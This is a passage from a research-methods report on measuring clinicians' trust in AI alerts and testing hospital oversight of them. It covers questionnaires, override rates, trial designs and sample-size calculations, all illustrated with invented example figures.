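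| Patient outcomes | Time to treatment, cardiac arrests, intensive-care transfers, deaths | Patient records | Continuously | Many other things affect them |
| Near misses and false-alarm harm | Danger that staff caught just in time; harm from unnecessary treatment | Reviewed sample, incident reports | Quarterly | Few cases, and staff report few of them |
| Skill without AI | Accuracy on test cases with no alert | Special test | Before launch, then yearly | People may try harder in a test |
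| Time and cost | Staff time per patient, including checking; oversight hours; fees | Logs, observation, accounts | Before launch, then yearly | Logs miss work away from the computer |

### How much oversight is there?

Two hospitals can each have an AI committee that meets monthly and still differ greatly in what they do. In this invented example, both use the same alert for six months.

| | Hospital C | Hospital D |
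|---|---|---|
| Planned checks completed | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Alerts compared with patients' notes | 240 | 20 |
| Complaints answered within 14 days | 18 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| Faults corrected | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Days to correct each fault | 4, 9 and 30 | 5, with the other still open after 120 |

Hospital C clearly does more, but some simple summaries would make Hospital D look better. Hospital C takes an average of 14 days to correct a fault, while Hospital D takes 5 if researchers count only the fault it corrected, so they need to include open faults too. They should also count from when each fault began, which they can estimate from the monthly performance figures. If they count from when somebody notices the fault, a hospital that takes three months to notice and a day to act will seem very quick.

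The number of complaints is even harder to interpret. Hospital C may have received 20 complaints because its staff have more trouble with the alert, or because they have learned that complaints get a reply. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording planned work, such as monthly checks, separately from work that responds to trouble. With management's consent, they could also send every hospital the same test complaint and time the reply.

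Kirchhoff and colleagues include software updates, override patterns, safety reviews and readiness to work without the tool among their governance measures. They do not combine these into a single oversight score, which would probably hide too much. A hospital could score highly by reviewing hundreds of alerts without ever correcting a fault. It is better to report the components separately, along with the staff hours they took, which the study also needs to calculate costs.

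### Recording changes in the tool

A three-year study may span several versions of the software. Researchers need the date of every change to the version, the alert threshold, the data feed and the screen that clinicians see. Vendors may update language models without notice, so researchers could also give these models the same test questions every month and compare the answers.

The invented figures below show why the dates matter. Each quarter, nurses estimate what share of the ward alerts are correct.

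| | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Alerts that were correct | 24% | 15% | 25% |
| Nurses' average estimate | 30% | 29% | 18% |

The June figures suggest that version 2.2 made the alert worse, that nurses took a while to notice, and that the vendor had fixed the problem by the time their confidence fell. With only the March and September figures, nurses would seem to have lost confidence in a tool that had slightly improved. A hospital that saw this pattern would have a good reason to tell nurses about the repair.

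### Choosing a trust questionnaire

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found ten studies that measured trust with interviews or rating scales of 5, 6, 7 or 10 points. Results from different measures are hard to compare, so a long-term study at least needs to ask the same questions throughout.

A long-term study could use one of several published questionnaires. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the widely used Trust in Automation Scale and a short form of it. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, developed a scale for health advice generated by AI. Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Questionnaire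 to Assess the Radiologists' Views*, developed ATRAI-14 for radiologists. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence* used an existing AI trust scale with nurses.

| Questionnaire | Questions | Who answered | What it covers | Limit for a long-term study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation Scale | 12 | Online volunteers reading about imaginary systems | One system | Too long to repeat often |
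| Its short form | 3 | Online volunteers | One system | Predicted intentions, not behaviour |
| TAIGHA | 10, or 4 in the short form | 385 members of the British public | Trust and distrust in one piece of advice | Not tested on clinicians |
| ATRAI-14 | 14 | 90 Moscow radiologists, including trainees | AI in radiology generally, including career fears | Does not measure trust in one tool |
| AI trust scale | 8 | Nurses | AI generally | Can reward uncritical trust |

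The wording of individual questions affects what a trust score measures. The nurses' scale includes "I would rely on AI without hesitation", so a nurse who sensibly checks each alert would score lower than one who does not. In the Trust in Automation Scale, "I am familiar with the system" counts towards trust. If a nurse's answer to that question rose from 1 to 7 over a year of use, their average score would rise by half a point even if they trusted the alert no more than before.

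Trust scores also predict behaviour only weakly. Kopka and colleagues gave people advice that differed from their first opinion and recorded whether they changed their minds. The correlation between trust scores and changing their minds was 0.35 for TAIGHA and 0.24 for the Trust in Automation Scale. The analysis included only 146 people, so the difference between the questionnaires could be due to chance. Even a correlation of 0.35 means trust scores accounted for only about 12% of the variation in whether people followed the advice.

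TAIGHA measures trust and distrust separately because they are not exact opposites. A nurse may expect an alert to be useful and still feel uneasy about acting on it. The questionnaire covers one piece of advice at one moment, and Kopka and colleagues do not present it as a long-term measure.

Researchers also need to know how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Vasilev and colleagues asked 20 people to complete ATRAI-14 twice, 14 days apart, and found a reliability of 0.89 out of 1. A rough calculation from the spread of scores suggests that one person's score would have to change by 4 or 5 points out of 36 before chance was an unlikely cause. The confidence interval for the reliability runs from 0.67 to 0.96, and at the lower end the score would have to change by nearly 8 points. Averages for large groups can reveal smaller changes.

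The three-question short form is probably the most practical choice for frequent use, though researchers should first test it on the clinicians they plan to study. A measure designed for clinicians who use warning scores would be better. Sloss's *Adapting a scale to assess clinicians' situational trust in AI* describes a plan to adapt a six-question questionnaire about self-driving cars for this purpose.

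None of these scores shows whether trust is deserved. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* found no formal analysis of calibration in any of the six studies it reviewed. A simple start would be to also ask nurses how many of every ten alerts are correct, and how many of every ten patients who need the emergency team get an alert beforehand. At the imaginary hospital, the right answer to the first question is between two and three, and the right answer to the second is six. Nurses who answered "seven" to the first question would be overestimating how often the alert is correct, however much they said they trusted it.

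Researchers should ask the trust questions separately for stable and very ill patients, since Darla and colleagues found a large difference between the two groups. They should not ask during a real decision, because thinking about trust could change what the clinician does. For a similar reason, Choudhury and colleagues had participants in their experiment accept or reject the advice before answering the trust questions.

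### Following the same people

Average trust in a tool can rise even if nobody comes to trust it more. Suppose a hospital has 100 nurses, of whom 60 rate their trust in an alert at 5 out of 7 and 40 rate it at 3. Over two years, 6 of the nurses who gave a 5 and 20 of those who gave a 3 leave, and the hospital hires 26 replacements who all give a 5. If nobody changes their rating, the average still rises from 4.2 to 4.6.

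| | At launch | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Original nurses who rate trust at 5 | 60 | 54 |
| Original nurses who rate trust at 3 | 40 | 20 |
| New nurses who rate trust at 5 | 0 | 26 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The average has risen by 0.4 points, although no individual's trust has changed. If each of the 74 original nurses had lost 0.2 points of trust, the average would still have risen, to about 4.45. Two anonymous surveys would then make the hospital's efforts look successful, even though trust had fallen among all the nurses whose scores could be compared.

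How often sceptics leave because of AI is unknown, but those who leave may well differ from those who stay. Melnick, Fong and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Electronic Health Record Use and Clinical Productivity*, followed 314 American physicians and found that those who spent less time on the electronic record were more likely to leave. The study was not about AI, but it shows that physicians who stay may use computers differently from those who leave.

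To avoid mistaking staff turnover for a rise in trust, researchers should give each clinician a code that links their answers over time. The main result should be the change in trust among clinicians who answered more than once, with new staff reported separately. A short exit questionnaire would show how much leavers trusted the tool and whether it influenced their decision to leave. An outside body should hold the list that matches codes to names, because nurses may be less frank if their managers can identify them.

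Some clinicians will stay but stop answering, as happened even within a single session in the study by Rainey and colleagues. The software logs still cover these clinicians, so researchers can check whether they began to reject more advice before they stopped responding.

If 80 of the 100 nurses answer at launch and 15% of staff leave each year, about 49 of the 80 will still be there after three years. If four in five of those answer again, only about 39 nurses will have answered at both the start and the end.

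### What clinicians do with the advice

A long-term study would have to record what clinicians do, because their answers to questionnaires may not match their behaviour. In one study covered by the review of trust and calibration, people's trust ratings fell after they saw the AI make errors, but they relied on its advice almost as much as before. Strong and colleagues found favourable changes in clinicians' behaviour in only 11 of their 57 studies, far fewer than the number that reported gains in trust.

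Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend that logs record whether the tool was working, whether it showed its advice, to whom and when, and what that person did next. These details keep researchers from counting an unseen alert as a rejected one. For the ward alert, acting on it might mean that the nurse reassessed the patient or called a doctor within 30 minutes.

For tools that suggest a diagnosis, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's answer and the final decision. Researchers can then count how often the AI turned a wrong decision into a right one, and how often it did the reverse. Writing down an initial decision takes time and may itself make clinicians more careful, so doing this for only a sample of cases would be sensible.

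Logs can be badly wrong about what clinicians did. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) read the notes for 382 medication alerts in a Korean emergency department. The logs had recorded 182 of these alerts as accepted, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor had gone ahead with the original prescription, often by ordering the same drug again within 48 hours. The alerts followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, but the problem would be the same with AI tools.

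A long-term study would also need reviewers to judge whether the advice was right. For example, in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, researchers randomly selected 300 overridden alerts, 200 from the prescribers with the highest override rates and 100 from the rest. The reviewers did not know any prescriber's override rate. This method works well for checking whether overrides are justified, but it cannot detect automation bias because it leaves out the advice that clinicians accepted.

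Each quarter, reviewers might examine 40 ward alerts that nurses acted on, 40 that they rejected and 40 patients who had no alert. Because the three groups are the same size in the sample, researchers would have to weight the results by how common each group is on the wards. If two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every case, they would need 60 hours between them.

The reviewers should not know how the patient fared, since rejecting an alert looks much less reasonable after a death. They will also sometimes disagree. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Park and colleagues' reviewers reached 0.47 when judging alerts and only 0.28 when judging doctors' responses. Reviewers' standards may also shift over three years, which could look like a change in clinicians. Having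 reviewers judge some of the first year's cases again each year would reveal such a shift.

### What a falling override rate can mean

The override rate, the share of advice that clinicians reject, is easy to calculate but can mislead, because whether a fall is good depends on which advice clinicians have stopped rejecting. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports a fall from 88% to 33% and treats it as evidence that the AI and clinicians were better aligned. Strong and colleagues also count lower override rates as a favourable change in behaviour.

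The table gives invented results for 1,000 pieces of yes-or-no advice. The override rate falls from 30% to 25% in three different ways.

| | Year 1 | Year 3, better judgement | Year 3, complacency | Year 3, better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 800 | 800 | 800 | 900 |
| Correct advice rejected | 160 | 80 | 160 | 180 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 140 | 170 | 90 | 70 |
| Override rate | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
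| Wrong final decisions | 220 | 110 | 270 | 210 |

With better judgement, clinicians reject less of the correct advice and more of the wrong advice, and their mistakes halve. With complacency, they accept more wrong advice and make 50 more mistakes than in year 1. In the last column, they still reject 20% of correct advice and 70% of wrong advice, but the tool gives less wrong advice. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell these hospitals apart, and Penda's "left in red" rate has the same limitation.

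A high override rate can also be reasonable. Park and colleagues found that doctors overrode 92.9% of the 382 alerts, but reviewers considered 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, since only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant. Despite this high figure, doctors ignored 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. The researchers had chosen alerts that doctors often overrode, so the percentages do not apply to the whole system.

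*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts and found override rates from 46% to 96%. Reviewers considered between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. That range is too wide for a hospital to use another hospital's figure, so it has to review its own cases.

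Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest breaking down overrides by specialty, ward, seniority and role. A senior doctor who rejects nearly every alert may be getting alerts that are too basic, while a junior who accepts nearly all of them may need training.

### Patients and work

Before launch, researchers should choose outcomes that the tool could plausibly change. For the ward alert, the main outcomes could be the time from the first signs of danger to a doctor's review, and the number of cardiac arrests on the wards. The study should also count deaths, though most will have nothing to do with the alert. The figures should cover every patient on the wards, to avoid the problem of extra diagnoses that may have affected the COMPOSER study.

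*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes also counting near misses, inappropriate recommendations and failures to escalate, where someone should have called for more senior help but nobody did. Staff report too few of these events for a study to rely on incident reports alone, so the reviewers should look for them in their sample.

A long-term study would need to count harm from false alarms separately. For each false alert in the sample, reviewers could record any blood test, antibiotic or transfer that followed and any complication within 30days. They would also need to consider other patients. If a doctor spends 20 minutes with someone who is well, a sicker patient may have to wait, and nothing in either patient's record will link the delay to the alert.

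Researchers could measure nurses' skill without AI by having them assess written or simulated cases before launch and similar ones each year. Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend regular case review without AI, particularly where trainees do less independent reasoning than before. Tests are artificial, so researchers should also compare how quickly nurses respond to deteriorating patients when the software is down. Outages will be rare, and staff may be unusually alert during them.

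Time measures must include checking the tool's output and any other work the tool creates. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* argues that studies of AI scribes should also count the effects on other staff who rely on the notes. If a scribe saves a doctor two minutes but causes a pharmacist to spend five minutes clarifying a prescription, it adds three minutes of work overall.

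A long-term study should report all these results by patient group. Sánchez points out that a clinician at the bedside cannot check whether a tool is fair, because unfairness appears only across many patients. The tool may miss more emergencies in one group, or nurses may respond more slowly to that group's alerts even when they are equally accurate. If nurses act within 20 minutes for most patients but take 35 for those who need an interpreter, retraining the software will not fix the delay. Researchers should name a few groups in advance, because some differences will appear by chance if they make dozens of comparisons.

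### A schedule

| Period | What researchers collect |
|---|---|
| 6 to 3 months before launch | Patient outcomes, staff time, skill without AI, existing oversight |
| 3 months before launch | Tool performance in shadow mode, clinicians' decisions without its advice, what they expect of it |
| Launch to month 3 | Trust every month; first reviewed sample |
| Months 4 to 12 | Trust and reviewed sample every quarter; skill, time and cost at month 12 |
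| Year 2 | Trust every six months; reviewed sample every quarter; skill, time and cost at the end |
| Year 3 | Same as year 2, with a final comparison of original and new staff |

The study would collect data on oversight, tool changes, logs and patient outcomes throughout. It would give questionnaires most often at the start, because the Brisbane radiologists seem to have formed lasting opinions within weeks. Researchers should report answers from before launch separately, because those answers can only reflect expectations.

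The shadow period shows what clinicians do without advice, so researchers should not later credit the alert with calls to doctors that nurses were already making. Two or three years of follow-up then allow time for the software to be updated, skills to fade and nurses to join who have never worked on the wards without the alert.

Rules outside the hospital may change during a long study. Sánchez reports that the European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for most AI medical devices until 2 August 2028. A European hospital that launched a tool in 2027 would have to take on new oversight duties partway through the study, so researchers should record when the hospital began to prepare for them.

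Hospitals already hold much of the necessary data. Routine records cover deaths, transfers, treatment times, prescriptions and staff turnover, and the software can usually supply alerts and clinicians' responses to them if the contract gives the hospital access. Measuring trust, skill without AI and most aspects of oversight would take new work, as would the reviewed sample. A hospital with little money could send fewer questionnaires or test skills only at the start and end of the study, but it should keep the reviewed sample, because without it nobody can tell whether clinicians are accepting the right advice.

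## How could a study isolate the effect of oversight?

Even with perfect records, comparing two hospitals would not show that oversight had made one of them safer, because hospitals with strong oversight tend to have more money, more staff and better data, any of which can protect patients. In the 2024 American survey, Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals using the leading brand of records software tested most of their predictive models for accuracy, compared with 52% of hospitals using other brands. A study reported by Healthcare Dive also linked local testing to high operating margins.

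Hospitals that use AI differ from those that do not in much the same ways. After adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals belonging to a system were 24 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive AI. Researchers can adjust for recorded characteristics such as bed numbers and profits, but not easily for unrecorded ones such as how good the head nurse is.

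Hospitals also tend to introduce a tool and its oversight at the same time. *Development and preliminary evaluation of an AI-enhanced three-dimensional integrated quality model* describes a hospital in Hangzhou, China, that introduced an AI platform for its operating theatres along with staff training, firmer protocols and support from leaders. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot attribute the improvements to the AI alone. Comparing published studies does not solve the problem, because Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, found that few papers on prediction models in routine use described any ongoing monitoring.

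### A factorial trial

A factorial cluster trial can test both whether a ward alert helps patients and whether stronger oversight helps hospitals that already have the alert. Researchers recruit hospitals and randomly choose half of them to receive the alert. Separately, they randomly choose half of all the recruited hospitals to receive intensive oversight, which creates four groups. The invented results below show the share of deteriorating patients who wait too long for a doctor.

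| Late reviews | Basic oversight | Intensive oversight |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 30% | 27% |
| Alert | 26% | 19% |

The alert reduces late reviews by 4 percentage points with basic oversight and by 8 with intensive oversight. Intensive oversight reduces them by 3 points without the alert and by 7 with it. A hospital that introduced the alert and intensive oversight at the same time would see a fall of 11 points and could not tell what had caused it.

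Hospitals without the alert can still do much of the work of intensive oversight, because it is ordinary quality improvement, such as reading the notes of patients who deteriorated and discussing them with nurses. Including these hospitals lets a study measure what that work achieves by itself, which in this example is 3 of the 7 points.

The usual analysis compares all hospitals with intensive oversight against all those without it, and would give an average effect of 5 points. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* explains that this works well when one intervention is unlikely to change the benefit of the other. But here the benefit of oversight probably depends on whether the hospital has an AI tool. Researchers would need to test the difference between the 7-point and 3-point effects, which statisticians call an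 interaction.

Testing an interaction often takes four times as many participants as a comparable two-group trial, according to *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health*. The estimate is much less precise because it depends on four groups that each contain a quarter of the hospitals, instead of two groups that each contain half.

A cheaper trial would give every hospital the alert and randomise only the oversight. It would estimate the 7 points but not how much of the improvement depended on the AI. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for studies of AI in heart imaging, would class this as a type 3 hybrid trial, which mainly tests how an organisation introduces a tool. Type 1 trials mainly test the tool's clinical effect, and type 2 trials give both aims equal weight.

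### Starting hospitals at random times

In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually receives the programme, and researchers randomly choose the order in which the hospitals start. The Wisconsin trial of an AI scribe used this design because UW Health could not introduce the software to everyone at once, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*.

Researchers have used the design for sepsis alerts and for organisational programmes. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* sets out a trial on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert ran hidden on every ward for two months, then became visible on five more wards every two months. In *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse*, ten American hospitals began a programme of reviewing prescriptions and advising doctors, with one more hospital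 starting every two weeks after a 24-week baseline. That trial did not involve AI, but it shows that researchers can randomise when hospitals begin this kind of oversight.

Researchers could give every hospital the same AI alert with basic oversight, then switch each one to intensive oversight at a randomly chosen date. The main difficulty is that the intensive periods come after the basic ones. If late reviews are falling everywhere because hospitals are hiring more doctors, the intensive periods will look better even if intensive oversight has no effect.

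Statisticians can try to separate the programme's effect from the general trend. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, point out that the models used for this often assume the same trend at every site. That assumption is risky when a study includes only a few, very different hospitals. The analysis also usually averages the programme's early and late effects, so a programme that needs six months to find and correct faults could look weak in a short trial.

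Hemming and Taljaard generally prefer a parallel trial, in which half the hospitals receive the programme while the other half do not. The comparison hospitals can receive it afterwards. A stepped-wedge trial makes more sense when the alternative is no randomised trial, or when the team can start only a few hospitals at a time.

### Comparing changes without randomisation

If hospitals have already chosen their own oversight, researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison hospitals from the change in the hospitals that strengthened their oversight. The figures are again invented.

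| Late reviews | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that strengthened oversight | 24% | 18% | −6 points |
| Other hospitals | 30% | 28% | −2 points |

The two groups are 10 points apart at the end, but they were 6 points apart at the start. Difference-in-differences subtracts the starting gap from the final one, which gives an estimated effect of 4 points. *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies* explains that difference-in-differences can remove the influence of fixed differences between groups, including unmeasured ones, as long as their effect stays the same. A long-standing advantage in staffing would therefore not distort the result.

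The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the change in oversight. That assumption would fail if, for example, a wealthy hospital strengthened its oversight and hired another night doctor in the same year. Researchers should compare the groups' trends over several earlier years, although similar past trends cannot rule out a difference that arises later.

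Such studies also need a "before" period in which nobody is using what is being tested. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports on an AI scribe in a network of emergency departments. In its "before" period, two or three pilot clinicians who already used the scribe finished their notes 8.6 hours sooner than the other 248 clinicians. After the wider launch, 166 users finished 3.6 hours sooner than 179 non-users. The users' lead had shrunk by 5.1 hours, but this change could easily be due to chance. The researchers attribute the result to the tiny pilot group, but a larger one would not have fixed the comparison, because its members would also have been using the scribe already.

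If hospitals strengthen oversight in different years, a study needs a different analysis than if they all do so at the same time. *Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide for evaluating American state policies, helps researchers choose a method based on how many places changed, whether they changed at the same time, and whether there are places that didn't change to compare them with.

### Following one hospital's trend

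A single hospital can use an interrupted time series to estimate the effect of a change in oversight. The hospital estimates the trend in monthly results over a long period before the change, then projects that trend forward. The estimated effect is the difference between the projected and actual results after the change.

Suppose the share of late reviews fell from 20% to 15.2% over the two years before intensive oversight began, a drop of 0.2 percentage points a month. If that trend had continued, the share would have been 12.8% a year later. If the actual share is 10.8%, it has fallen by 4.4 points since intensive oversight began, but only 2 points of that fall go beyond the existing trend.

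*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) stresses that the change being studied needs a clear starting date. Researchers should also say beforehand whether they expect a sudden drop, a gradual improvement or both. Oversight often lacks a clear starting date. For example, a hospital may form a committee in January, begin monitoring in June and start answering complaints in September.

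Other events that happen at about the same time as a change in oversight can look like effects of that change. In one case cited by Amusa and colleagues, sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic and the model was temporarily out of use. A comparison hospital helps expose such events, but researchers still have to decide how to include it in the analysis. Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, tested four ways of doing so on simulated data because the choice had received little attention.

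### When the comparison hospitals improve too

Randomisation protects against many of these problems, but it cannot keep comparison hospitals from improving. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this a "rising tide". One of their examples is a British hospital safety programme whose aims included helping ward staff recognise deteriorating patients. Nurses' observations improved markedly, but they improved about as much at hospitals outside the programme.

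Another example is MERIT, a randomised trial of hospital emergency teams. The researchers counted cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive-care admissions and unexpected deaths. An earlier study had suggested a rate of 26 per 1,000 admissions, but the rate was only about 7 before the new teams started. It then fell further in hospitals both with and without the new teams, with no significant difference between the two groups.

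In a trial of AI oversight, the control hospitals could easily strengthen their own oversight, since American hospitals have been testing more of their models each year. If both groups improved equally, the trial would show that the intensive programme added little to what hospitals were already doing, not that oversight is useless. Researchers should therefore measure oversight in both groups and collect routine data from hospitals outside the trial. Improvement at those hospitals too would suggest a wider trend.

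Contamination occurs when the effects of an intervention spread from one trial group to the other. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues excluded 306 visits in which patients had seen clinicians from both groups. A configuration error also briefly gave some comparison clinicians access to the AI. Clinicians from both groups who worked in the same building could also discuss cases, which would make any benefit of the tool look smaller.

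Researchers can limit software access to selected nurses more easily than they can limit the effects of oversight. If an analyst repairs a faulty data feed, every nurse who uses that installation of the software gets the better alert. Researchers can randomly assign training or personal feedback to individual nurses, but they have to assign repairs, thresholds and software updates to a whole installation.

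Agweyu and colleagues tied their trial to one model version, which makes the result easier to interpret. But a trial of oversight should not freeze the software for three years, because catching bad updates is part of what oversight is for. Instead, the vendor should offer each update to both groups on the same day, and researchers should record when each hospital installs it. Delays caused by intensive oversight can protect patients from harmful updates but also deprive them of useful ones.

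### How weak can the comparison be?

No ethics committee should allow a trial in which some hospitals use an untested alert that nobody can switch off. Every hospital in a trial needs basic safeguards, including local validation, an off switch and a way to report danger. A trial can therefore measure only the effect of additional oversight, which will probably be smaller than the effect of oversight compared with none.

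There must also be real doubt about whether the extra work helps. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that without such doubt, researchers cannot justify delaying a programme just to measure its effect. Doubt is reasonable here because monthly reviews might catch faults sooner, or they might take skilled staff away from patients and change very little.

In a trial that compares levels of oversight, researchers cannot keep every discovery within one group. If a hospital with intensive oversight finds that the software ignores patients who have just had surgery, the researchers have to warn every hospital using the same version, because withholding the warning would be indefensible. The warning makes the groups more alike and the benefit of oversight harder to detect.

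### How many patients?

A trial that uses patient outcomes needs to be very large. Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of patients, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. If they could assign patients individually, the number needed in each group would be:

Patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985] ÷ (0.020 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The size of the expected benefit matters most because the formula squares it, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

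A trial that assigns clinicians needs more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this similarity on a scale where 0 means that sharing a clinician makes no difference. With *m* patients per clinician, researchers multiply the sample by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

With 91 patients per clinician and an assumed ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1.9, so each group needs about 20,500 patients, or about 225 clinicians. The Kenyan trial analysed less than a quarter as many, about 4,700 patients per group, and was planned to detect only a halving of treatment failures. Even with the design effect of 1.5 assumed for that trial, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 16,200 patients per group.

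The study would need even more patients if clinicians' workloads were uneven. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a formula for this adjustment. If the standard deviation of clinicians' patient numbers is half the average, the design effect rises from 1.9 to about 2.1, and each group would need nearly 23,000 patients.

Assigning oversight to whole hospitals makes the trial larger still.

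| What researchers assign | Patients in each | Assumed ICC | Design effect | Patients per group | Clinicians or hospitals per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 91 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 20,500 | 226 |
| Hospitals | 2,000 | 0.01 | 21 | 226,500 | 114 |
| Hospitals | 2,000 | 0.002 | 5 | 53,900 | 27 |

Patients at the same hospital see different clinicians, so their results may be less alike than those of patients who share a clinician. The last row may therefore be more realistic, but a study would still need 54 hospitals in total.

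Recruiting more patients at each hospital helps only up to a point, because extra patients make the estimate for that hospital more precise but don't show how hospitals differ. Hemming and colleagues show that the number of clusters in each group must be greater than the sample size needed under individual randomisation multiplied by the ICC. Here that means more than 108 hospitals per group with an ICC of 0.01, or at least 22 with an ICC of 0.002, however many patients each hospital contributes.

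### Does trust carry the effect?

Suppose a trial finds that intensive oversight reduces late reviews by 5 points and raises nurses' trust by half a point on a seven-point scale. Across the wards, each extra point of trust is associated with 4 points fewer late reviews. Researchers commonly multiply 0.5 by 4 and attribute 2 of the 5 points to the increase in trust.

That conclusion could be wrong, because the researchers randomised oversight and not trust. Wards with enough staff may trust the alert more and also respond to it faster. Oversight may also have led to the repair of a data feed, which made the alert more accurate. Nurses would then trust it more and doctors would see patients sooner, but the increased trust would not have caused the improvement in care. Similarly, prompt responses to TREWS alerts may not have caused all of the lower mortality associated with them. Good results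 can also increase trust, since a nurse who sees the alert catch an emergency has good reason to trust it more.

The calculation can also miss a benefit, because nurses who learn that only 24% of alerts are correct may trust each alert less but make better decisions.

Measuring trust before the decisions it might affect would help to rule out reverse causation, but not the influence of staffing or repairs. A stronger study would randomise something that changes what nurses believe about the alert without changing the alert itself. For example, wards using the same alert could be randomly assigned to receive monthly figures on its accuracy either now or later. This would not isolate the effect of trust, since the figures might help nurses make better decisions without changing their general willingness to rely on the alert. It would show whether giving nurses the figures is worthwhile, which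 is probably more useful to a hospital than knowing the effect of trust alone.

### A feasible study

A parallel trial with 40 hospitals could test intensive oversight of the ward alert. Every hospital would use the same product and have some basic oversight.

| | Basic oversight | Intensive oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Local validation and staff training | Same |
| Safety | A named doctor can switch the alert off; staff can report danger | Same |
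| Monitoring | Monthly automatic check of alert numbers and missing data | Staff also compare 40 alerts a month with patients' notes |
| Feedback | None after the launch training | Monthly accuracy figures for each ward |
| Complaints | Urgent ones answered immediately | All answered within 14 days |
| Updates | Installed after the vendor's tests | Run in shadow mode first |
| Threshold | Changed only for safety | Reviewed every quarter |

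Hospitals that share an installation or an AI committee would have to be assigned to the same group and count as one cluster. The trial should include both independent hospitals and hospitals in large systems, since independent hospitals currently test their models least. Researchers would sort hospitals by size, system membership and baseline results before assigning them at random, so that the groups started out similar.

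| Months | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Every hospital runs the alert in shadow mode and chooses a threshold |
| 4 to 9 | Every hospital uses the alert with basic oversight |
| 10 to 12 | Researchers assign the groups, and 20 hospitals set up intensive oversight |
| 13 to 24 | Main comparison |
| 25 to 36 | The groups continue, to show whether any difference lasts |
| 37 to 42 | The other 20 hospitals receive the intensive programme, unless it has proved harmful or useless |

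The main outcome would be the share of patients with dangerous vital signs whom a doctor reviews within 30 minutes. Researchers would define "dangerous" by fixed limits, so that the alert did not determine which patients counted. If the share is 60% with basic oversight and the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.05, detecting a rise to 70% would require 18 hospitals in each group, each with 1,000 such patients over the year. Recruiting 20 per group would allow two in each to drop out.

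The trial could easily miss a smaller benefit. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take at least 74 hospitals per group. Forty hospitals are also too few to detect a modest change in deaths, so the researchers should report deaths and cardiac arrests with confidence intervals but not base the main conclusion on them. The researchers would also measure trust, reliance, harm from false alarms, staff time and costs.

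Outside clinicians would review the same number of cases at every hospital. They would withhold the results from the hospitals until the trial ended, because reporting them would itself be a form of oversight. An independent safety board would still report any dangerous fault to every hospital using that version of the tool. Reviewing 120 cases per hospital each quarter, as in the measurement plan, would take 9,600 hours a year across 40 hospitals, or about six full-time reviewers.

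The main analysis would keep each hospital in its assigned group, even if the hospital skipped some of the planned work. Otherwise, hospitals that completed the programme might look better only because they had more staff. The study would separately report how much oversight each hospital delivered.

When the comparison hospitals received the programme in month 37, researchers could randomly assign half of their wards to get the accuracy figures immediately and the other half six months later. Nurses on different wards might share the figures, so the difference between the two groups would probably understate the effect of the figures.

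Every hospital in the trial has the alert, but maternity wards where it does not run could serve as a check. If intensive oversight brought doctors to patients sooner on those wards too, the reviews would probably have improved the hospital's response to emergencies in general. A gain only on wards with the alert would be better evidence that overseeing the AI had made the difference.
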